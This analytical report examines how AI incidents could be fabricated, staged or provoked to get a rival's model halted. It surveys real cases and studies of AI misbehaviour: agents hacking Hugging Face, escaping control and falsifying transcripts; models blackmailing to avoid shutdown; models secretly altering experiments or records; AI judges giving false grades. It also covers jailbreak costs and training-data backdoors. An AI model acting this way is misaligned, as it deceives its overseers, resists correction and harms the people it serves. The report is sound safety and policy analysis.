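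The investigation also included some good checks. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators objected that this was incomplete, it gave them a second, overlapping set found with a simple search. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to its author. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of that week's messages. A company with something specific to hide would have taken a risk by allowing this.

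Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, in small and obvious ways as far as the investigators could tell. A log is weaker evidence when the system it describes may have been able to alter it. In a dispute, an accuser can dismiss a log that clears the developer, and the developer can claim its model falsified an incriminating one, so records held by someone else become more valuable. In this case, the transcripts showed the agents losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the day Hugging Face reported cutting them off.

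These limits cast little doubt on whether the attack happened, because Hugging Face's evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI's cooperation. But they matter a great deal for judging how dangerous the models are and how well OpenAI manages them, which an authority would need to know before halting anything.

### What other people did with a real incident

A coalition of 15 states quickly urged OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. This limited halt would leave OpenAI free to sell its products but would put the burden of proof on the company.

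The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. MyChesCo pointed out that this differed from OpenAI's account, in which the model never left internal use. The word may only have been careless, but a mistake like this could widen a halt from tests to sales by implying that the incident involved a released model rather than a failed internal test.

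Two lawsuits followed. One, in September, asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and the company called it meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, seeking an injunction and civil penalties. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly reporting 27 such incidents (YAC News, 2026, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

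The gap between 80 and 27 might mean that OpenAI hid most of its failures, or that the two counts used different definitions. The wording has also changed in the retelling. Katz (2026) writes in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that the agents escaped containment more than 80 times, which sounds worse than a loss of control and may not mean the same thing. Any trigger based on incident counts would face this problem.

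Rasser would give an agency 72 hours to check an urgent claim. Counted from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, that period would have ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI's staff found the connection. The agency could have confirmed that AI agents had carried out a serious attack, but not whose agents they were. Hugging Face didn't know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. During those few days, someone who wanted to hurt a particular developer could have blamed the attack on it. Nobody is known to have tried, but it would have been much easier than staging an incident.

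### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its human operator refused permission for some strikes, the drone killed the operator for preventing it from earning points. After further training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

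The story spread around the world at the start of June, and some headlines left out the word "simulated". The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Within about a day, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that the Air Force had never needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

Of these cases, this one is the closest to a fabricated incident, since the event never happened and the only evidence was Hamilton's account. But there is no sign that he meant to deceive anyone, and neither he nor the Air Force had much to gain. His retraction settled the matter because he was the only witness. The Air Force's denial couldn't have settled it alone, because an institution accused of losing control of a weapon would probably deny it whether or not it was true. A dishonest complainant would not have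 retracted, and an investigator would then have had to prove that no such test took place.

The story was believable partly because AI systems do find unintended ways to earn rewards, as the agents in ExploitGym did three years later. A plausible mechanism makes an account worth checking, but a false account can have one too, since anyone inventing an incident would start from the published research.

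### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, where people could read posts but supposedly not write them. Screenshots soon circulated in which agents seemed to plan private channels or languages that humans couldn't follow. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into three of the most widely shared. He traced two to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and found that the third post did not exist.

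Stewart's institute opposes advanced AI, so a story about agents conspiring would have suited it. That makes his debunking more credible than the same finding from an AI company. The security company Wiz then reported that an exposed database had let outsiders alter posts on the site, and that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents. The site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person using a script.

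A post was fabricated if a person wrote it in an agent's name or edited a screenshot, and real but staged if a person told an agent what to post and then presented the result as the agent's own idea. To an outside observer, both look like an agent posting unprompted. The most alarming screenshots were discredited within days, but nobody can say for certain how much of the rest was spontaneous. The people with a known motive were selling apps, and none is known to have wanted a developer halted.

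### Vetting incidents from social media

*Scheming in the wild*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier for its nine-point credibility score, faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. The study collected more than 180,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X, and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, fewer than one for every 200 transcripts. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7 times, so growing interest in the subject is less likely to explain the whole increase.

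Scoring a report lower when an innocent explanation fits equally well is a sensible way to filter out misunderstandings, such as a user mistaking an ordinary error for deceit. It does much less against forgery, because a competent forger would write a transcript with no innocent explanation, which might score better than an honest user's messy evidence. Exposing the forgery requires evidence from outside the post, such as the developer's own record of the conversation.

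The method is suited to showing trends, because a few forgeries among 698 incidents would hardly change them. But if one incident were enough to trigger a halt, a single forgery could matter a great deal. People who post incidents on X today have little to gain but attention. If a rule made such posts worth $100 million to a competitor, the share of forgeries would presumably rise, so a low share now wouldn't show that the vetting was good enough for a halt.

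### Has anyone engineered an AI incident to stop a competitor?

No publicly documented AI incident has turned out to be the work of someone trying to stop a competitor. The Fable 5 order came closest, but Amazon's finding was genuine.

This is only mildly reassuring. Until June 2026 there was little reason to stage an incident, because no government had taken a frontier model off the market over a reported one. A well-staged incident would also appear in the record as an accident. Of the cases here, only the Hugging Face intrusion was investigated thoroughly enough that staging would have had a good chance of being exposed. Even if a third of all serious incidents were staged, there would be a two-in-three chance that the first one examined closely was genuine.

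| Case | Claim in dispute | Who stood to gain | What settled it | How long it took | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI staged or exaggerated an attack by its own agents | OpenAI, through publicity; advocates of open models; campaigners for regulation | The victim's earlier disclosure, and matching records at both companies | 5 days to identify the source, about 6 weeks for detailed reports | The exact prompt, the wider pattern, and the count of 80 or 27 |
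| Air Force drone, 2023 | An AI drone killed its operator in a simulation | Nobody obvious | The only witness withdrew his account | About a day after the story spread | How a thought experiment came across as a test |
| Moltbook, 2026 | AI agents were conspiring to hide from people | Sellers of messaging apps for agents | Tracing the screenshots to their sources, and a security review of the site | Days | How many posts agents wrote unprompted |

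## Experiments on provoking failures, authenticating records and judging claims of fakery

No company is known to have engineered an AI incident to stop a competitor, so experiments are the best guide to how hard it would be and how often a check would expose it. Researchers have measured what it takes to make a model fail, how reliably a test can tie a text to a model, and how people react when someone calls a true report fake. Few of them were studying halts, so their results apply only indirectly.

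### What it costs to provoke a failure

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for weaknesses, compared the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts under identical conditions. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking or chemical weapons. For each model, they estimated what an attacker with their toolkit would spend to find one.

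The cost of finding a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between models. An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field cost $58 to find, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

Fable, which the US government had taken off the market in June, was one of the two best-defended models in July. This doesn't prove that the order was wrong. FAR.AI published its results four weeks after Fable returned with a new classifier, so they may overstate how well defended the withdrawn version was. Amazon had also found a narrow way around one safeguard, which is different from a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI held back some attacks and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise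 increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also reported that every system tested was eventually jailbroken. For some models, though, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

If every model can be jailbroken for some amount of money, a jailbreak alone is weak evidence that the model's developer is unusually dangerous. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 20% chance that an accused model is as poorly defended as Grok 4.5, which costs an average of $58 to jailbreak, and an 80% chance that it is as well defended as Fable 5, which costs an average of $14,000. If each dollar spent on a given model has the same small chance of producing a jailbreak, someone who spends $300 has a 99% chance of breaking the weak model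 and a 2% chance of breaking the strong one. A success at that price raises the probability that the model is weak from 20% to 92%. Someone who spends $100,000 will almost certainly break either model, so a success leaves the probability at 20%.

Larkfield's competitor, with $5 million to spend, could pay for a $14,000 search about 350 times. It could also lie about the cost. To learn anything from the cost, an authority would have to run the search itself, with a fixed budget, on several developers' models.

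Even then, the price of a jailbreak reflects the strength of the safeguards and is a poor measure of what an attacker gains by getting past them. Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, so an authority would have to measure the two separately. It would also have to consider that attackers may move to other models, as FAR.AI's researchers expect people to do when one model refuses them. Halting a well-defended model could therefore send them to one that costs $24 to jailbreak, although a less capable model might be less useful to them.

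### Did the blackmail experiment force its result?

The best-known provoked failure comes from an experiment by a developer, Anthropic, described in its 2025 paper *Agentic Misalignment*. AI models managed the email of a fictional company. Each model read that it would be shut down that afternoon and that the executive responsible for the shutdown was having an affair. In one version, the model had also been instructed to serve American interests, a goal that the company was abandoning and the replacement model would not share. In another, the model faced only the threat of replacement. Anthropic ran each version 100 times on each of 16 models and counted how often each model threatened to expose the affair.

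| Model | Blackmail with conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | Blackmail with the threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

With neither the threat nor the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had defended the Fable order, called the study irresponsible. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get their headline and had left blackmail as the only logical result. He described the models as following a form of instruction.

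He was right about a good deal of this, and Anthropic had already said much of it. Its researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, and had removed honest alternatives, for instance by implying that the rest of the board could not be reached. Anthropic acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together might have encouraged the models to use both. It knew of no such behaviour in real use.

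Revising a prompt 200 times greatly affects what the result means. A model that misbehaved under only one prompt in a hundred would have an 87% chance of misbehaving under at least one of 200. Someone who reported only the successful attempt would have provoked an incident and hidden how many attempts it took.

But no one had told the models to blackmail, and the scenario did not force them to, since GPT-4o usually did something else and Llama 4 Maverick always did. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is a poor result for an explicit prohibition. The experiment shows that these models could blackmail under pressure, but not how often they would.

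It is even less clear how the models would act if they believed the situation was real. The researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. In 65% of 500 runs it concluded that it was, and it blackmailed in 6.5% of those. In 21% of runs it judged the situation real, and it blackmailed in 55% of those. Sceptics can point out that the model usually recognised the test, and Anthropic could reply that it behaved worse when it didn't. Both arguments depend on the model's stated reasoning matching what drove its behaviour, which Anthropic said it could not assume.

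In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a more general version of Sacks's complaint. They compared research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. That work collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues asked for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions and less language that attributes human motives to models. They took the danger seriously and thought that bad evidence would discredit warnings about it. Anthropic's study did have a control condition, so the warning about cues applies to it more than the warning about anecdotes.

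### Newer models, and how a test can pick the culprit

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning it never blackmailed anyone, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. A perfect score doesn't guarantee good behavior in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Teaching a model to explain why some actions are better than others improved its behavior in a wider range of situations.

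A developer could patch a symptom by training on the reported fault until its model passed a repeat of the complainant's test. Before ending a halt, an authority would therefore need to test the model on new scenarios that the developer had not seen.

Researchers who look for new failures still find them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models from six developers into simulated jobs. They ran the first two scenarios below 20 times per model, and in the third they collected 90 grades per model under each set of instructions. The model that came out worst depended on the scenario:

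- When the job was to run an experiment that the model had objected to, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something similar once, and ten other models never did.
- When a company founder wanted help hiding a payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 6.
- When the job was to grade another model's behaviour, Anthropic's Claude models gave false grades far more often than the others.

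A complainant with access to all three scenarios could make Google, DeepSeek or Anthropic look like the dangerous one by choosing which to report. Running every model through the same test doesn't solve this if somebody developed the test using one of them. Lynch and colleagues warned that they had done this, and that their rates could not be used to rank the models. Small samples are also a problem, because a model that never fails in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. FAR.AI's comparison is less vulnerable to these problems because it applied one toolkit to all four models and their results differed so widely.

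In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases.

Sacks also said that, a year after the blackmail study, nobody had seen such behaviour outside the laboratory, but that claim is now doubtful. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its contribution, to pressure him into changing his mind. According to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that it had found 19 actions outside the agents' instructions in 122 test runs with seven models, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

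The institute said that autonomy and deception had appeared "without specific prompting". Anthropic replied that the testers had deliberately removed many of the protections in its products, as eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* reported. Both statements are true, because the testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters against misuse, but did not ask for deception. Whether a failure was provoked is a matter of degree, so a report needs to state the test conditions as well as what the model did. These results are strong evidence about the models but much weaker evidence about the products that customers could buy.

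### Planting a behaviour before training

Someone could also tamper with a model before it is trained, because developers train models on text from the public web, which anybody can add to. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much planted text it takes to give a model a hidden behaviour. They chose a harmless one, in which the model would produce gibberish when given a particular phrase and otherwise work normally.

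Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. A hundred documents weren't enough to teach the models the planted behaviour, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to tamper with.

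A planted behaviour would suit a staged incident, because the failure would be real and ordinary testing could miss the fault beforehand. But the experiment did not demonstrate a usable plot. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish would embarrass a developer without alarming a government. In a separate experiment, the researchers made a model obey harmful requests when a phrase appeared, but they did this during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. An attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied that route less than planting text on the web. In an experiment that planted a switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the hidden behaviour. The attacker would also have to wait for a developer to collect the planted documents, train on them and release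 the model.

The results also suggest a way to investigate. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger mostly failed to set off the implanted behaviour. If a reported failure disappears when investigators remove one odd phrase from the complainant's prompt, they have reason to suspect planting and can search the training data for that phrase. Finding it would show that the failure was arranged, but probably not by whom. It also wouldn't entirely clear the developer, because others could exploit the same weakness to plant documents in its training data.

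### Checking whether a record is genuine

When a complainant produces a transcript, an authority first has to know whether the accused model wrote it. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into its model's choice of words. Readers don't notice it, but a detector can find it. The dangerous error here is a false positive, in which the detector attributes a forger's own writing to the model.

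That error can be rare. The detector in *TANGO* (2026) flagged none of 500 unmarked texts on one of the models tested, so the true rate is probably below 0.74%. At that rate, an authority that received 60 forged transcripts in a year would wrongly authenticate fewer than one on average. A test on 500 texts can't establish a much lower rate. *TextSeal* (2026) used a million unmarked Wikipedia passages for its check, and finding no false flags among that many would lower the limit to about 4 in a million.

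These rates describe innocent text, but a forger may start from a real conversation. *DualGuard* (2025) points out that a watermark often survives when somebody inserts harmful content into marked text, so the mark becomes false evidence against the developer. Sturdier watermarks make this problem worse. *DualGuard* proposes a second signal to help distinguish the model's words from later additions. Until such methods are well tested, a watermark can show that a model wrote much of a transcript, but not that it wrote the most harmful sentence.

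The absence of a watermark proves little unless the developer marks everything its model writes. Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave the mark out. Detection also gets harder when nobody knows which model to suspect. Most detectors must divide text into tokens the same way the model does, and with the wrong division they do little better than chance, according to *ByteMark* (2026). Testing for many models also makes a false match more likely. If 20 independent tests each have a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false match is 18%. These problems matter little when a complainant names the model, but they would have mattered while Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

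Even an honest complainant may name the wrong model. Many customers reach a model through a reseller, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that nothing in the exchange proves which model answered. It cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave output that did not match the originals, possibly because the provider had substituted a cheaper or compressed version. A halt based on a failure at one of those services might punish Meta for something its own model would not have done. *One Token Is Enough* proposes identifying a model by its pattern of one-token answers to trivial questions, which would let investigators test the service itself.

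The most exact check is to replay the conversation by giving a trusted copy of the model the same input and comparing its output with the record. Small numerical differences between computers can prevent an exact match, so *DiFR* (2025) also fixes the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. From 300 tokens of output, the method could tell a heavily compressed copy of a model from the original with a score (AUC) above 0.999. Given one output of each kind, it would rank them wrongly less than once in a thousand times. A forged passage should differ from the model's output far more than a compressed copy's would, but the test didn't measure this. The method needs the model's weights and the original random numbers, which the developer holds if the model is closed. Unless an auditor had access to them, the accused company would have to run the check itself.

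Logs can support or contradict a transcript only if nobody has altered them. Most AI agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), and agents had falsified some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes computing a short code from each record as soon as it exists and storing the code somewhere that the company can't change. Any later edit to the record would produce a different code. The paper works through an example involving a cloud security team but does not test the system, so it gives no error rates. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar proposal. The codes should almost never fail, but a record that was already false when its code was computed would pass the same check as a true one.

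| Check | Fabricated | Staged | Provoked | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Exposes text the model never wrote, if the developer marks all output | No help | No help | No help |
| Identifying the model | Exposes a complaint against the wrong model | Exposes a secretly substituted model | No help | No help |
| Replay | Exposes forged or altered output | No help, since the output is real | No help, since the output is real | No help |
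| Sealed logs | Expose later edits and missing conversations | Can show who changed what beforehand | Can show how many attempts came first | Can restore context that the complainant left out |

The checks with published error rates deal almost entirely with fabrication, probably the form a well-funded rival would be least likely to choose. Sealed logs could help with all four forms but have been tested least. For an inflated finding, the most useful check is still to try the technique on other models, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

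### AI systems as judges

Investigators increasingly use AI to read transcripts because there are too many for people to read, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. Lynch and colleagues found false grades when they gave AI judges 18 transcripts and asked whether a Claude model had followed an instruction. The model had refused on ethical grounds in all 18, so the right answer was always no.

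Some judge models were told that answering "no" would help train such refusals out of future models. Under this condition, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that a "yes" would count against the behaviour, the error rates on the same transcripts were 17% and 3%. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate to 7%, but it then mostly failed to give a usable answer. Models from other developers were wrong in 1% to 14% of cases, though Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects on which Claude models tend to object.

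Nobody has tested whether an AI judge would change its verdict if it knew that the verdict could halt a developer's model. The experiment gives reason to worry that it would, particularly when the judge comes from the accused company or a competitor. It takes little effort to leave the consequences out of the judge's instructions and to use judges from several developers.

### When the accused calls a true report fake

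A developer with a real failure to hide can claim that a rival invented it. Political scientists call the benefit of such a lie the *liar's dividend*. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched news stories about real political scandals, then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In some responses the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, either to make people unsure what to believe or to rally core supporters against opponents.

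Schiff and colleagues found that both versions of the false misinformation claim raised support for the politician among voters of different parties, and raised it more than apologising or staying silent did. The claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support.

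Evidence of an AI incident is usually text, such as a transcript or a log, so it belongs to the more vulnerable of those two kinds. Each exposed forgery would also make a developer's next denial more believable, even if that denial were false. A developer that denied everything would then do better with the public than one that admitted a fault, which is a bad incentive in a system that relies on companies to report their own failures.

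An authority should be harder to fool than the public, because its officials can demand the logs and don't support a developer the way voters support a party. The surveys also asked about politicians, whom people expect to lie, and measured opinions right after participants finished reading. The fact-checking result probably carries over best, because it suggests that a quick, credible check removes most of what a false denial gains.

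### Officials who don't know who did it

Two sets of exercises show how officials might handle the uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Participants played the president's national security team after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They began without knowing who was behind it, and learned in the second half, set a week later, that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

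Participants most wanted to know who was responsible, because their preferred responses were incompatible. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help locking down networks quickly. They also looked for measures that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised.

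Halting one developer's model helps only if that model caused the incident, so an official under pressure might either delay a necessary halt or blame a developer too early. Someone who wanted to frame a developer would benefit from the second mistake.

The exercises can't be used to estimate how likely either mistake is, because they had no control group and the organisers made small changes between runs. About two thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former officials. More importantly for this question, the organisers never gave participants a false attribution. A run in which forged evidence pointed to a developer would directly test whether officials notice the forgery.

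Newer exercises came closer to a decision about halting a model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members dealing with criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without thresholds agreed in advance, they debated what they were facing when they needed to respond. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on its developer, which had an incentive to play them down.

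In the second half, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. The officials had been able to pressure FlowGPT's developer, but they had no similar influence over a model that anyone could download.

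## Staged and invented incidents used against rivals in other fields

The officials in those exercises never had to ask whether somebody had arranged the incident to mislead them. People in other fields have faced that question for well over a century, and some of their cases are documented in court records, archives or official findings. Six cases from electricity, war, finance and medicine show how such schemes worked and how long they lasted. One of the six involved a real attack that was falsely described as staged.

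### Animals killed with a competitor's current

In the 1880s two systems competed to light American cities. Thomas Edison's companies supplied low-voltage direct current, which flows one way and could reach customers only about a mile from the generator. George Westinghouse supplied alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers raised its voltage to send it long distances, then lowered it before it entered a building. In the spring of 1888 several New Yorkers died after touching high-voltage wires in the streets.

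In June 1888 Harold Brown, a largely self-taught electrical engineer, wrote to a New York newspaper demanding a legal limit of 300 volts on alternating current. The limit would have removed the technology's main commercial advantage, which makes it similar to the exclusionary product standard in Salop and Scheffman's theory. When other engineers challenged him, Brown gave a public demonstration at Columbia College. He shocked a dog repeatedly with direct current, at up to 1,000 volts, then switched to alternating current and killed it with 330 volts. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had probably weakened the animal, so four days later he killed three more dogs with alternating current. In December he killed four calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory while Edison watched. The audience included members of a medical society that was advising New York on how to electrocute condemned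 prisoners, and the society recommended alternating current.

Brown openly arranged the killings, so they were not staged in the full sense, but he hid who was helping him. He presented himself as an independent engineer worried about public safety, although Edison had lent him a laboratory and the help of Edison's chief electrician. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* published 45 letters stolen from Brown's office. They showed that Edison's company had given him $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for the state's executions, and that Thomson-Houston, another Westinghouse competitor, had helped him get them. The treasurer of Edison's company had also asked him to send pamphlets to every legislator in Missouri at the company's expense.

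Brown's claim was partly true, because alternating current is more dangerous than direct current at the same voltage. But a dog's death at 300 volts showed little about the danger inside a home, where transformers had already lowered the voltage. New York never adopted his limit, and bills to restrict alternating current narrowly failed in Ohio and Virginia. Exposure neither stopped Brown's campaign nor led to any rule requiring such experts to name their backers. In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sold alternating current itself.

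### The germ warfare charge of 1952

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China joined in at once, and by 8 March its foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, was alleging that 448 American aircraft had dropped such insects over north-east China within a week. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) reports that millions of people around the world marched in protest.

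China and North Korea refused repeated offers of an investigation by the World Health Organization and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They instead invited a commission organised by the World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation, and chaired by Joseph Needham, an eminent Cambridge scientist who sympathised with the Chinese revolution. The commission spent about two months in the region and endorsed the charge in a 669-page report. According to Leitenberg, it did no field investigation of its own, as Needham acknowledged in interviews. Its only bacteriologist was a Soviet delegate and a general in the security services.

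Scientists in Britain, the United States and Australia objected that the insects named don't carry those diseases and would have frozen to death in the Korean winter. These objections were sound but didn't settle the matter. In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents, which the historian Kathryn Weathersby translated in full in *Deceiving the Deceivers*. Most date from the months after Stalin's death in 1953. Former Soviet advisers described helping the North Koreans create false areas of infection and setting off explosions near the visiting scientists' lodgings to frighten them into leaving. According to a memorandum by Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief, two prisoners sentenced to death had been deliberately infected. In May 1953 the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations were fictitious and recommended that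 he drop them.

There are serious objections to these documents. Somebody copied them by hand in a closed Russian archive, so scholars had no photocopies, stamps or file numbers. *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'* also questions the motives of the unnamed source, who gave them to a journalist on a right-wing paper. Beria was collecting testimony to ruin a rival, in a system that routinely extracted false confessions. Weathersby acknowledged this, but pointed out that the whole Soviet leadership had acted on the testimony, even though this insulted its most important ally. She also thought the texts were too complex and interwoven to forge easily.

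In *Comment on Milton Leitenberg's article*, Endicott and Hagerman defended the original charge. They had seen secret messages in which Chinese leaders seemed to be trying to understand events, and argued that hoaxers would have no reason to do this. They also argued that the United States had a crash programme to develop biological weapons, and that captured American airmen who had confessed to germ attacks recanted under threat of court martial. CounterPunch (2021) also cited intercepted messages in which Chinese and North Korean units reported attacks.

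These arguments show that many people on the Communist side believed the charge, but it could still have been fabricated. Weathersby thought that nervous field commanders had raised an honest alarm and that Mao continued the campaign after learning it was wrong. Later evidence supports the fabrication. A Russian archive published Mao's full telegram to Stalin in 2010, and in 2016 Leitenberg obtained two more records showing that Soviet leaders had discussed the matter on the date given in the copies. Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health service in Korea, called the affair a false alarm in his memoir. He recalled that his staff found no plague or cholera, and that an assistant spent five days fetching plague cultures from China to show visitors. According to Leitenberg, the only biological weapon the United States had produced by the end of the war was a wheat disease, which nobody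 had accused it of using.

It remains unclear who began the deception. Moscow abandoned the charge after about 14 months, but China and North Korea have never withdrawn it. The documents took 46 years to reach the public. The UN General Assembly voted in April 1953 to investigate, but Moscow advised its allies to reject the resolution. The affair produced no new rule for judging such accusations.

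### A default arranged to trigger a payout

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays out if the company misses a payment. Unlike with ordinary insurance, the buyer does not need to own any of the debt, so someone can profit from a company's default without having lent it anything.

In 2017 Hovnanian, a large American homebuilder, was struggling to refinance its debts. GSO Capital Partners, part of the investment firm Blackstone, offered it a loan on unusually cheap terms if it would deliberately miss an interest payment. GSO had bought credit default swaps on Hovnanian's debt, which would pay out when the company defaulted. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York describes the deal in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018).

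Under the standard contracts, a missed payment counted only if it came to at least $1 million. A Hovnanian subsidiary would therefore buy $26 million of the company's bonds, and Hovnanian would withhold the $1.04 million in interest due to that subsidiary. Hovnanian had the money and would pay interest to every other holder of those bonds. The missed payment was also small enough not to put the company in default on its other debts. GSO also arranged the refinancing to increase the payout. Swap sellers pay the difference between a bond's face value and the market price of the company's cheapest bond, so the refinancing included new long-term bonds at a low interest rate, which investors would value well below face value.

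Solus Alternative Asset Management had sold $260.5 million of these swaps. If the cheapest bond had fetched half its face value, Solus would have owed about $130 million because Hovnanian hadn't paid $1.04 million to its own subsidiary. Solus also offered Hovnanian a cheap loan, on terms that would have made a deliberate default costly, but Hovnanian preferred GSO's offer, and Solus then sued.

The judge refused to block the deal in January 2018. She found that money could compensate Solus for any loss, and that the swap market's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), could change its own definitions. She did not decide whether the scheme was illegal manipulation. In April the US derivatives regulator said it was looking at whether such deals were manipulation (BloombergQuint, 2018). Hovnanian skipped the interest payment on 1 May, but GSO and Solus settled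 at the end of the month. Hovnanian paid the interest before its grace period ran out, and no swaps paid out.

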